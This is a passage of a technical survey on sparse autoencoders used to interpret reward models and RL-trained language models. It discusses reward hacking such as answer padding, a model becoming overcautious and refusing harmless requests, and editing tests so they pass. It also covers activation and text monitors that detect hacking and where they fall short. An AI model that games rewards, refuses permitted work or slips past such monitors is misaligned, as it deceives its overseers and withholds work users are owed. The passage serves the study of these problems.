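A reward model outputs a single score, which makes it easier to analyse than a game-playing agent or a robot policy. An SAE can split the score into contributions from individual features, so researchers can see which ones raise or lower it. They hope to find flaws before another model exploits them. If a reward model favours long answers, a language model trained on its scores may learn to pad its answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers have also trained SAEs to detect reward hacking in the language model itself.

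### Splitting a score into features

Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a linear one that produces a single number. If h is the last hidden vector, the score is R = w·h + b, so an SAE can split it in the same way as the Q-values of the Ms. Pac-Man player. With feature values fᵢ, directions dᵢ, and e for the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild, the score is

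R = Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·e + constant

Each feature adds its value times a fixed weight, w·dᵢ, to the score. In an invented example, a reward model scores a short, correct answer and a long, padded one. The SAE has three features, and the constant term is zero.

| | Weight | Value, short answer | Contribution | Value, long answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
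| "long" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| "hedging" | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Error term | | | 0.2 | | −0.1 |
| Score | | | 3.6 | | 4.1 |

The long answer wins by 0.5 points, and the "long" feature accounts for 2.8 points in its favour. Without that feature, the short answer would win by 3.2 to 0.9.

Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt by minimising −ln p, where p = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_chosen − R_rejected)) is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. This probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, R. For the scores in the table, the model predicts that raters prefer the long answer 62% of the time, and adding 10 points to both scores would not change that prediction. A feature that is equally active on both answers therefore has no effect on the predicted preference, however large its contribution to each score.

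The weights are also causal in a limited sense, because raising a feature's value by 1 changes the score by exactly its weight. No ablation is needed to confirm this. But the sum doesn't show why a feature fires or whether its label is right, and a preference for length may be spread over dozens of features with small contributions. The error term can also matter, since an SAE that explains 99% of the variance of h can still get the score badly wrong if the remaining 1% lies mostly along w.

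Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (led by Luke Marks, not the Sam Marks quoted earlier) made an early attempt to study learned rewards with SAEs, without using this decomposition. They finetuned small Pythia models by reinforcement learning to write positive text about films, and compared the models' features before and after. To avoid features that arose by accident in training, they trained two SAEs of different sizes on each model and kept the features that matched best across the two. In Pythia-70M, 21 of 50 feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films after finetuning, compared with 13 of 50 before. If the features were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The team also thought it implausible that 13 of the original model's 50 features were about film reviews. All the texts used to label the features were film reviews, so GPT-4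 may have described a general feature for negative opinions as one for negative film reviews.

### A reward model that computes its score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the error term by making the SAE part of the reward model. They build this design, called SARM, in two stages.

1. They train a TopK SAE on activations halfway through a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, where they expect to find information about the whole sentence.
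2. They discard the layers above that point and the SAE's decoder, then add a linear layer that computes the score as Σ zᵢwᵢ from the feature values zᵢ. They train this layer and the remaining layers of the language model on about 80,000 preference pairs, while keeping the SAE's encoder fixed.

SARM calculates its score by adding up feature contributions, so the sum is exact. RewardBench 2 tests how well a model picks the better answer, and the table compares SARM's results on it with those of ordinary reward models and a language model used as a judge. The baseline scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

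| Model | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

Skywork-Llama-8B is the most informative baseline, since it comes from the team that assembled SARM's training data. SARM-4B beats it by 1.8 points, but more than two thirds of this gain comes from one of the six categories, "ties", which covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM scores lower on safety (91.3 compared with 94.2) and factuality (68.5 compared with 69.7). The results suggest that a reward model of this size can have a readable score without losing much accuracy. The comparison includes no ordinary reward model similar in size to the smaller versions of SARM.

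To test whether the SAE helps, Zhang and colleagues replaced its encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. An SAE trained on all tokens instead of only the last token of each sentence scored 71.5. They did not include a simpler baseline with a linear layer placed directly on the same halved model. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of the training data and the shorter network.

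The random encoder still reached 68.4, presumably because the layers below adapted to it during training. Those layers could also adapt to the real encoder, and so change what its features stand for. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features after this training, so the labels describe the finished model, but they don't show that the features are still the ones the SAE found in ordinary text.

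Some feature labels don't match their examples well. A feature labelled as derogatory and offensive has a negative weight, as it should, but its examples include advice to live frugally and use aliases. A feature labelled as ethical considerations has a positive weight and fires on "feel free to ask". Two other features with positive weights, labelled "Calculations and programming" and "General advice", share an example sentence about reusable code. SARM reads only the last token of an answer, so some of these features may respond to the way helpful answers tend to end.

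Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the model's preferences by editing one feature's weight. They chose the feature with a scoring method from *SAFER* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers that looked for safety features in reward models. The method compares how features activate on chosen and rejected answers in safety data, and gives a high score to features that fire often in contexts associated with safety. After the team multiplied the top feature's weight by a constant, the model's scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else. This shows that the feature fires selectively, since changing its weight can't affect answers on which the feature is zero. The team reports the shift in scores but not how often the model's choice between two answers changed or whether the new choices were better.

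### Wrong steps with high scores

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. In a beam search, a language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from the highest-scoring ones. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) uses "reward hacking" for cases in which a mathematically wrong step gets a high score. For example, a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5 scored 0.973. The paper found such hacking in 49.5% of its incorrect solutions. No model is trained on these scores, so these are reward model errors that the search happens to select, not a strategy that a model has learned.

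Song and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of two reward models for mathematics. They labelled steps as hacked (wrong but highly scored) or normal (all others) and computed a t-statistic for each feature j:

tⱼ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀)

Here μ₁, σ₁² and n₁ are the feature's mean, its variance and the number of steps in the hacked group, and μ₀, σ₀² and n₀ are the same for the normal group. The team selected features with |tⱼ| above 4.

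They then removed the influence of a selected feature by averaging over its typical values. For each step, they set the feature to each of these values in turn, ran the rest of the reward model, and averaged the resulting scores, weighted by how common each value is. Suppose a feature is 0 on 80% of steps and 5 on the rest, and the reward model scores a step 0.6 with the feature at 0 and 0.9 with it at 5. The corrected score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, whether or not the feature was active on that step.

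The correction improved accuracy over the same search with uncorrected scores in all 12 combinations of three language models, two reward models and two benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. In a control, changing randomly chosen features left the scores almost unchanged. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected the scores of normal steps. Song and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a search that uses the random features, or a comparison with other ways of correcting a reward model.

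The t-test finds features that differ between the groups, but these features may still be related to correctness. With 10,000 hacked steps and 180,000 others, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be enough to pass the test. The normal group also mixes correct steps with wrong ones that scored low. A selected feature might indicate a superficial pattern that the reward model overrates, or a kind of problem on which the language model makes more mistakes. Comparing hacked steps with correct steps that scored equally high on the same problems would better distinguish these two possibilities.

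Song and colleagues describe their method as a backdoor adjustment, a standard way of removing the effect of a common cause. But the reward model computes the feature from the step, so the feature is an effect of the step, not a cause. The procedure neutralises the feature whether or not its influence is legitimate. The SAEs were also barely sparse. In the only layer whose training the paper shows, about 3,600 features were still active, nearly as many as the 4,096 numbers the SAE had to reconstruct.

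### Recovering a reward from behaviour

An outside auditor may have a trained language model but not the reward model behind it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate the reward from the difference between a model's answers before and after training. They give a network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the first. For five answers with scores R₀ to R₄, the network's probability of picking answer i is

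exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

If the network gives the trained model's answer a score of 2 and the others 0, this probability is 0.65, compared with 0.20 for guessing. They prove that, if training had raised the probability of each answer in proportion to the exponential of its reward, this task would recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In practice, the network learns whatever distinguishes the two models' answers, which can include side effects of training that the reward didn't encourage.

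To check the method, Beigi and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B models trained on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 chose the new models' answers over the original models' answers 46–49% of the time.

They then trained an SAE on the network's last hidden layer. Its loss includes an extra penalty on errors along w, which keeps the error term in the score small. To find features linked to hacking, they used about 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacked. For each feature, they took its average contribution to the score on these answers, subtracted its average on ordinary answers, and divided by its standard deviation on the ordinary answers. They flagged features with a positive contribution and a result above 2.

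This index is biased towards rare features. If a feature contributes 1 point on 1% of ordinary answers and 0 on the rest, firing on a quarter of the hacked answers gives it an index of 2.4. If it contributes 1 point on half of ordinary answers, the index can't exceed 1, even if the feature fires on every hacked answer. A common feature for length could therefore be missed unless its value also rose sharply.

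The method flagged 22 features for a model that had learned to write long answers, in four groups (elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding). It flagged 19 for a model that had become overcautious, including features for refusals and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features then served as a hacking detector. The table gives the detector's AUC for these two cases and for a synthetic case in which a model exploits the gap between two reward models.

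| Type of hacking | Reward score alone | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Overcaution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The feature detector used the labelled hacked answers, but the baselines did not. A linear probe trained on the same answers and the same hidden layer would be a fairer baseline, and earlier results suggest that it would perform well.

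Beigi and colleagues also penalised the flagged features during training to reduce the hacking. This cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model became slightly better at refusing harmful ones. InfoRM, the best of five existing methods they tested, cut refusals of harmless requests to 14.5%. They report no control run that penalised an equal number of unflagged features. The method also needs examples of the hacking in advance, so it is less useful for hacking nobody has noticed yet.

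### Monitoring a model while it writes

A monitor could also look for reward hacking in the activations of the language model doing the hacking. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built such a monitor for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They finetuned each model with adapters, small sets of added weights that change its behaviour. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks that state how the answer will be scored, with answers that exploit the scoring. One task in this style asks for a recommendation letter scored by its number of positive words, and the hack is to fill it with superlatives.

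The monitor works in four steps:

1. SAEs with 8,000 features each encode the activations of the model's last four layers at every generated token.
2. The monitor standardises the features and reduces them to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis.
3. A logistic regression for each layer, trained to tell the two adapters apart, outputs a probability of hacking for each token.
4. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

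Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on the two original adapters and on four new ones, which were trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples. They had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was a hack and measured the monitor's agreement with these judgments by F1 score.

| Hacking examples in finetuning data | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
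| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers GPT-4o labeled as hacks. If 90% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.95. The paper also gives no results for a classifier on raw activations, so it doesn't show whether the SAEs helped.

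The training labels are a bigger problem, because they recorded which adapter was running, not whether the answer was a hack. An adapter changes the activations on every token, including those of honest answers, so the monitor may partly detect traces of the finetuning. The average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, but these traces could also grow with that share. A simple check would be to run the same text through both adapters. If the monitor's output changed, it would be responding to something other than the answer.

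The monitor's signal also changed as the models wrote out their reasoning, fading in Llama and growing towards the end in Qwen. With 5% or 10% hacking examples, asking for reasoning before the answer raised the signal in Llama and Falcon. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify hacking in partly affected models, though they stress that this evidence is only correlational.

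It is unclear how much of this would apply to hacking that a model discovers during reinforcement learning. The paper mostly describes the finetuning as supervised training on examples, but according to its appendix, the team used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Either way, the hacks came from a dataset written to demonstrate them. A model that finds an exploit by itself, such as editing the tests that check its code, may use it only on tasks it can't solve honestly. Its developers would then have no separate hacking model to collect activations from. The monitor could still work if taught and discovered hacking look similar in the model's activations. Researchers could test this by applying the monitor unchanged to a model whose exploits a program has confirmed.

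### Monitors that read the text

Another way to detect reward hacking is to have a second language model read the answer. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking into one benchmark. It asked six language models, without further training, how likely each answer was to be a hack, using 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93%. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of the honest answers as hacks.

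The monitors did worse on long records of agents using tools, which most resemble the settings where developers worry about hacking. The four strongest models tested on all the data were 11–16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of such records than on the rest. The datasets also differ in length, labelling and type of task, so tool use may not be the cause.

Training a monitor on some of the datasets did not reliably improve its performance on others. Quan and colleagues finetuned a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each dataset once. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Fomin found a similar problem when testing classifiers on SAE features with malicious prompts from unseen datasets.

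These results can't be compared directly with the activation monitor's, even though both studies used School of Reward Hacks. The text monitors judged answers written for the dataset, while the activation monitor judged new answers by finetuned models. The activation monitor's study also treated GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels. Because GPT-4o reads the text, this test could show at best that the activation monitor matches a text monitor, not that it catches hacks a text monitor misses. A fair comparison would run both kinds of monitor, and a linear probe, on the same answers and take the labels from something other than a language model, such as a record of whether the tests were edited. Activations might then have an advantage where the text looks innocent, or where a developer wants to stop an answer before the model finishes it.

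### Behaviour, topic or style

A feature that fires on hacked answers could be responding to the hacking itself, the subject of reward hacking, or a style that hacked answers share. Examples chosen because they activate the feature won't show which, because the three tend to occur together. Quan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their benchmark. Some datasets had no honest answer to the same prompt as the hacked one, so the team took an honest answer from a similar task, and the hacked and honest answers may differ in style.

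The most decisive control keeps the answer the same and changes the task. A one-line program that returns 42 is a hack if the task was to write a general algorithm and the only test expects 42, but it is correct if the task was to return 42. A feature for reward hacking should fire only in the first case. Other examples can then distinguish between the remaining explanations.

| Test text | Feature for the behaviour | Feature for the topic | Feature for the style |
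|---|---|---|---|
| "Return 42" where the task needs an algorithm | fires | silent | fires |
| "Return 42" where the task asks for that constant | silent | silent | fires |
| An essay explaining reward hacking | silent | fires | silent |
| An agent edits the tests so that they always pass | fires | silent | silent |

The same design works for answer length. A long answer is appropriate when the user asks for detail, but it is padding when one sentence would do. The 22 features that Beigi and colleagues flagged for long answers have labels such as restatement and needless caveats, and they may detect only those patterns. That would still make them useful for finding padding, but it would not justify calling them reward hacking features, and they would be unlikely to fire when a model rewrites its own tests.

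## Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Even two SAEs trained on the same activations share only some of their features, so researchers can't compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning (RL) simply by training one SAE on each version. Three studies from 2026 avoid this problem in two ways. Two of the studies find that RL mostly strengthens or weakens features the model already had, while the third claims that RL also creates new ones.

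### Fixed SAEs and crosscoders

The simpler method is to train one SAE, freeze it, and apply it to every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Each feature then has the same direction at every checkpoint, and only its values change.

The other method is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes the activation a_O of the original model and the activation a_T of the tuned one, and computes a single list of features from which it rebuilds both:

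f = ReLU(E_O a_O + E_T a_T + b)

â_O = D_O f + b_O and â_T = D_T f + b_T

Each feature k therefore has two directions, d_O in the original model and d_T in the tuned one. The sparsity penalty is β Σ_k f_k (‖d_O‖ + ‖d_T‖), so a direction that one of the models doesn't need shrinks towards zero. The normalised relative norm measures how one-sided a feature is:

NRN = ‖d_T‖₁ / (‖d_O‖₁ + ‖d_T‖₁)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries. If d_O is (1, −1) and d_T is (3, −5), the sums are 2 and 8, and the relative norm is 8/10 = 0.8. A value near 0.5 indicates that the models share the feature, a value near 1 that it is only in the tuned model, and a value near 0 that it is only in the original. The relative norm compares the sizes of d_O and d_T, not where they point. For example, it is 0.5 when d_O = (1, 0) and d_T = (0, 1), even though they are perpendicular.

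### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study why RL on mathematics often improves performance in other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning can reduce it. (Dan Shi's team is different from the one that wrote the survey of superposition.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same roughly 47,000 maths problems. In RL, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward if the final answer was right. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives accuracy in percent on one maths test and two tests of general knowledge.

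| Model | Test | Original | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

The crosscoders covered the middle layer of each model. Their training text was half general text and half reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which is known for long worked solutions. After either kind of training, most features had a relative norm near 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning also produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, as well as some close to 0. RL produced very few at either end. A crosscoder trained on all three versions at once showed the same contrast, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

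Shi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to the type of training, since the data were the same. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning (5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻⁶). Larger updates could produce more one-sided features whatever the training method. Comparing checkpoints that had moved equally far from the original model would test this. The choice of text may also matter. The supervised model had learned to imitate long worked solutions, and half of the crosscoder's text was of that kind, so the crosscoder had a good chance of detecting that model's changes. It was less likely to detect changes that appear only when the RL model processes solutions in its own style.

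A crosscoder can also mark a feature as new when the original model already had it. Suppose that, on some token, a concept contributes 1 to the tuned model's activation and a smaller amount c to the original model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds these contributions as Q and P, its loss is

(1 − Q)² + (c − P)² + β(P + Q)

The loss is smallest when Q = 1 − β/2 and P = c − β/2, or P = 0 if c is less than β/2. With β = 0.4 and c = 0.2, Q is 0.8 and P is 0. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks entirely new even though the original model had the concept at a fifth of the strength.

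The penalty also doesn't stop a crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into two features, one for each model, because it totals P + Q whether the two directions belong to one feature or to two. A split concept adds one feature near 0 and another near 1, so researchers should look for pairs from opposite ends of the scale that fire on the same tokens. Both of the team's comparisons have this weakness, so it can't easily explain why their tails differ, but any particular "new" feature may be half of a split concept.

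### Features that carry over to other subjects

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind RL's gains on five question-answering tests outside mathematics. For each test, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right. They measured how much more active each feature was on the last token in the RL model than in the original, and kept the features that scored at least 20% of the highest score. The five lists overlapped heavily, with 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B appearing on all of them.

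Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Fixing them at a high value made the original models answer 13% to 56% correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

Shi and colleagues chose questions on which the RL model starts at 100% and the original at 0%, which makes both effects hard to avoid. A disturbance that changes the answers can only lower the RL model's score and raise the original model's. With four options per question, random guessing would raise the original model's score by 25 points. On PIQA, which was not used to choose the features and has two options per question, guessing would raise it by 50. Intervening on the features raised it by 28 and 33 points, respectively. Shi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen features, and no results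 for questions that the original model had answered correctly.

### One SAE for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, follow individual features with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, including the original model. They then pooled activations from all of the checkpoints and trained a single TopK SAE on them, with 12,288 features and 32 active at a time. The drift of a feature f is the change in its average value between the first checkpoint and the last:

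Δ_f = ā_f(last) − ā_f(first)

They averaged over the last token of each prompt, before the model had generated any text. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so drift can't come from differences in the text.

The features changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten of them. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Another table lists much larger values for individual features in layer 27, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing layers. Du and colleagues labeled the features by looking at the tokens that activated them as the model wrote its solutions. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting phrases.

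The emphasis on format reflects the reward, which counted an answer only if the model put it inside a required marker. Du and colleagues therefore scored the answers both with and without that requirement. They also steered the original model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activations.

| Version | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
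|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The reported confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so RL gained only four correct answers when format didn't count. Steering had about the same effect as RL, although the steering row shows the best of four strengths, chosen on the same problems. At the highest strength, the model solved almost none of the problems. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak.

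Two further tests support the idea that RL mainly brought out abilities the model already had. With the related Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the team found 29 problems that the original failed at its first attempt and the RL version solved. The original solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, but this test is easy to pass, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The second test put worked examples in the prompt, which raised the original model's accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, however, the examples raised its accuracy only to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL.

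Longer training also improved the model's answers, not just their format. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy was 40.8% when correct answers counted in any format, compared with 30.0% for the original model in that comparison. Switching off a set of features needed for arithmetic lowered the RL model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a set of format features changed it by less than one point. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that RL had gained in that experiment. The original model also activates these features, but their activity fades as it writes, while in the RL model it continues.

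### When the changes happen

The crosscoder study and Fixed-SAE Track differ on when RL changes features. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder at every fifth of the training run and listed the 50 features with the highest relative norm each time. The lists for supervised fine-tuning were similar from early on. The lists for RL had almost nothing in common from one checkpoint to the next until near the end, which suggested that RL keeps reorganising the model's features. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening happened within 50 steps.

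Part of the disagreement may come from the crosscoders. Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable, and they describe no step for matching them. Delisle and Tan found that retraining a crosscoder with a different seed can replace almost all of its top features, though they chose those features by their effect on the model. RL also leaves few features far from 0.5, so small errors can change which features rank highest. The first checkpoint came a fifth of the way through the run, after about 73 steps (47,000 problems at 128 per step). If this run resembled the one Du and colleagues studied, most of the strengthening had already happened by then.

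A fixed SAE avoids the matching problem but can miss concepts that it has no feature for. An SAE trained only on the original model would probably miss anything that RL added. Pooling the checkpoints reduces this risk, but a concept that appears only in the last few checkpoints is still rare in the pooled data, and SAEs learn common features best. A missed concept would add to the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In this study, that part grew only from 52.1% to 53.9% of the variance, which is evidence against large additions. But because the SAE missed more than half of the variance from the start, the finding that little changed applies only to the part it captures. Du and colleagues mention a synthetic test with features known to be new in their abstract, but they give no results for it in the paper.

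### Easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger claim about new features. RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards. The team had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try each training problem eight times. Problems it solved every time counted as easy, those it never solved as hard, and the rest as medium. The team then trained a separate copy of the model on each group.

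The algorithm, GRPO, compares a model's answers to the same problem. If answer i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

When four of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the others −1. When only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on the model, even if the model guessed. When all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem.

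The original model averaged 30.9% across five maths benchmarks. Training on easy problems raised the average to 33.6%, medium ones to 38.1%, hard ones to 31.9% and all of them to 37.6%. The 0.5-point gap between medium problems and the full set is not meaningful, because one more correct answer on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, adds 0.67 points to the average. The weak result for hard problems is more convincing, and in a 7-billion-parameter model, training on them even lowered the score slightly.

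In one run, the team trained the model on a single geometry problem that it had answered correctly without any reasoning. Its answers shrank from 511 tokens to 46 on average, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Du and colleagues' model also shortened its answers to training problems, from 205 tokens to 9, but it still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems.

To see what changed inside the models, the difficulty team used a temporal SAE, which divides its features into two groups. Training pushes the first group to have similar values on neighbouring tokens, as features for a topic or a stage of an argument would, and lets the second vary from word to word. The first group is also trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. The team trained the SAE, which had 24,576 features, on layer 16 of the final checkpoint from the run that used all the problems, then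 froze it and applied it to the other runs.

They ranked features by ReasonScore, a measure they took from work by Galichin and colleagues (2025) on models in the style of DeepSeek-R1. It starts from a list of words typical of reasoning, sorted into groups:

ReasonScoreᵢ = (μᵢ⁺ / Σⱼ μⱼ⁺) Hᵢ^α − μᵢ⁻ / Σⱼ μⱼ⁻

Here μᵢ⁺ is the average value of feature i on the listed words, and μᵢ⁻ is its average on all other tokens. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature responds equally to every group of words and 0 if it responds to only one, and α sets how strongly Hᵢ affects the score. Suppose a feature provides 2% of all activation on the listed words and 0.4% elsewhere, with H = 0.5 and α = 1. Its score is 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.004 = 0.006. If it fired only on "wait", H would be 0 and the score could not be positive.

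In the run on all the problems, 13 features had scores near zero at first and clearly positive scores at the end. One fires on "The final answer is", another on "we can write", and a third on the openings of solution steps such as "Identify the condition". The paper concludes that RL built reasoning behaviours that the original model lacked. The team also counted features whose scores rose in only one of the three difficulty groups, and found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones, even though hard problems helped the model least.

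A score near zero doesn't mean that a feature is missing, since a feature that responds equally to reasoning words and other tokens also scores about zero. The SAE is also biased towards making features look new, because it was trained only on the final checkpoint. If RL slightly rotates the direction of an existing concept, the SAE will fit the final direction and respond more weakly to the earlier one.

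The count for hard problems has another weakness. A feature was considered specific to one group only if its gain there was at least twice as large as in the others. A run that changes the whole model more will produce more such features. In the paper's example runs on single problems, training on the hard problem moved the model much further from its starting point than training on the easy or medium one.

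### Separating the model from its text

RL also changes what a model writes, and this alone can change how often its features fire. If a model starts writing twice as many line breaks in its solutions, a feature for line breaks will fire twice as often, even if the model would process any given text as before. This could explain a rise in the feature for "The final answer is". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* measures features along the models' reasoning, so if each checkpoint read its own solutions, the scores combine changes in the model with changes in the text.

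Running both versions of the model on the same text removes this problem. The text can come from either version, so it is best to try both. In an invented example, these are the average values of a feature for line breaks:

| | Text by the original | Text by the RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model reads it | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RL model reads it | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The feature rises from 0.10 to 0.33 when each model processes its own text, mostly because the texts differ. The original model reaches 0.30 on the RL model's text. Changes inside the model account for only 0.02 or 0.03, depending on which text is used.

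Crosscoders have this control built in, because both models must read the same tokens. Du and colleagues get it by measuring drift at the end of the prompt. However, shared text may not show what a model does in its own solutions. A model trained by RL to check its work might have a feature that becomes active only after the model has made a mistake and started to correct it. The original model's text may contain few such moments, so the right-hand column of the table is also needed.

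The two studies that used this control found few new features. The third found more, but its method makes it hard to distinguish new features from old ones that fire more often. The evidence therefore suggests that RL mostly adjusts existing features, at least in the models tested, which all had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics. Neither controlled study rules out a small number of new features.

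### Reasoning features and reasoning words

A feature that fires on a worked solution may respond to the reasoning or just to words such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, designed tests to distinguish the two. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires on reasoning, does not fire on other text containing the same typical phrases, and still fires when the reasoning is paraphrased.

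They use a simple model to explain why SAEs might prefer the words. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has a fixed part of size 1 along one direction, produced by a word such as "wait". The rest, also of size 1, varies from one solution to the next and is spread over 100 other directions, with about 0.1 along each. If an L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.3 and sets any smaller than 0.3 to zero, the word keeps a coefficient of 0.7. A coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds 0.3 in size only 0.3% of the time, so the rest almost vanishes, even though the SAE has all the right directions.

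For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that differed most between worked solutions and general web text. One of the SAEs they used, from Galichin and colleagues, covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This model learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers by supervised fine-tuning, so its features show at most what it picked up from an RL-trained model.

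1. *Adding words.* They found the words on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active.
2. *Writing counterexamples.* For the remaining features, a language model guessed what the feature detects. It then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of solutions that should not. It could try up to ten times. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

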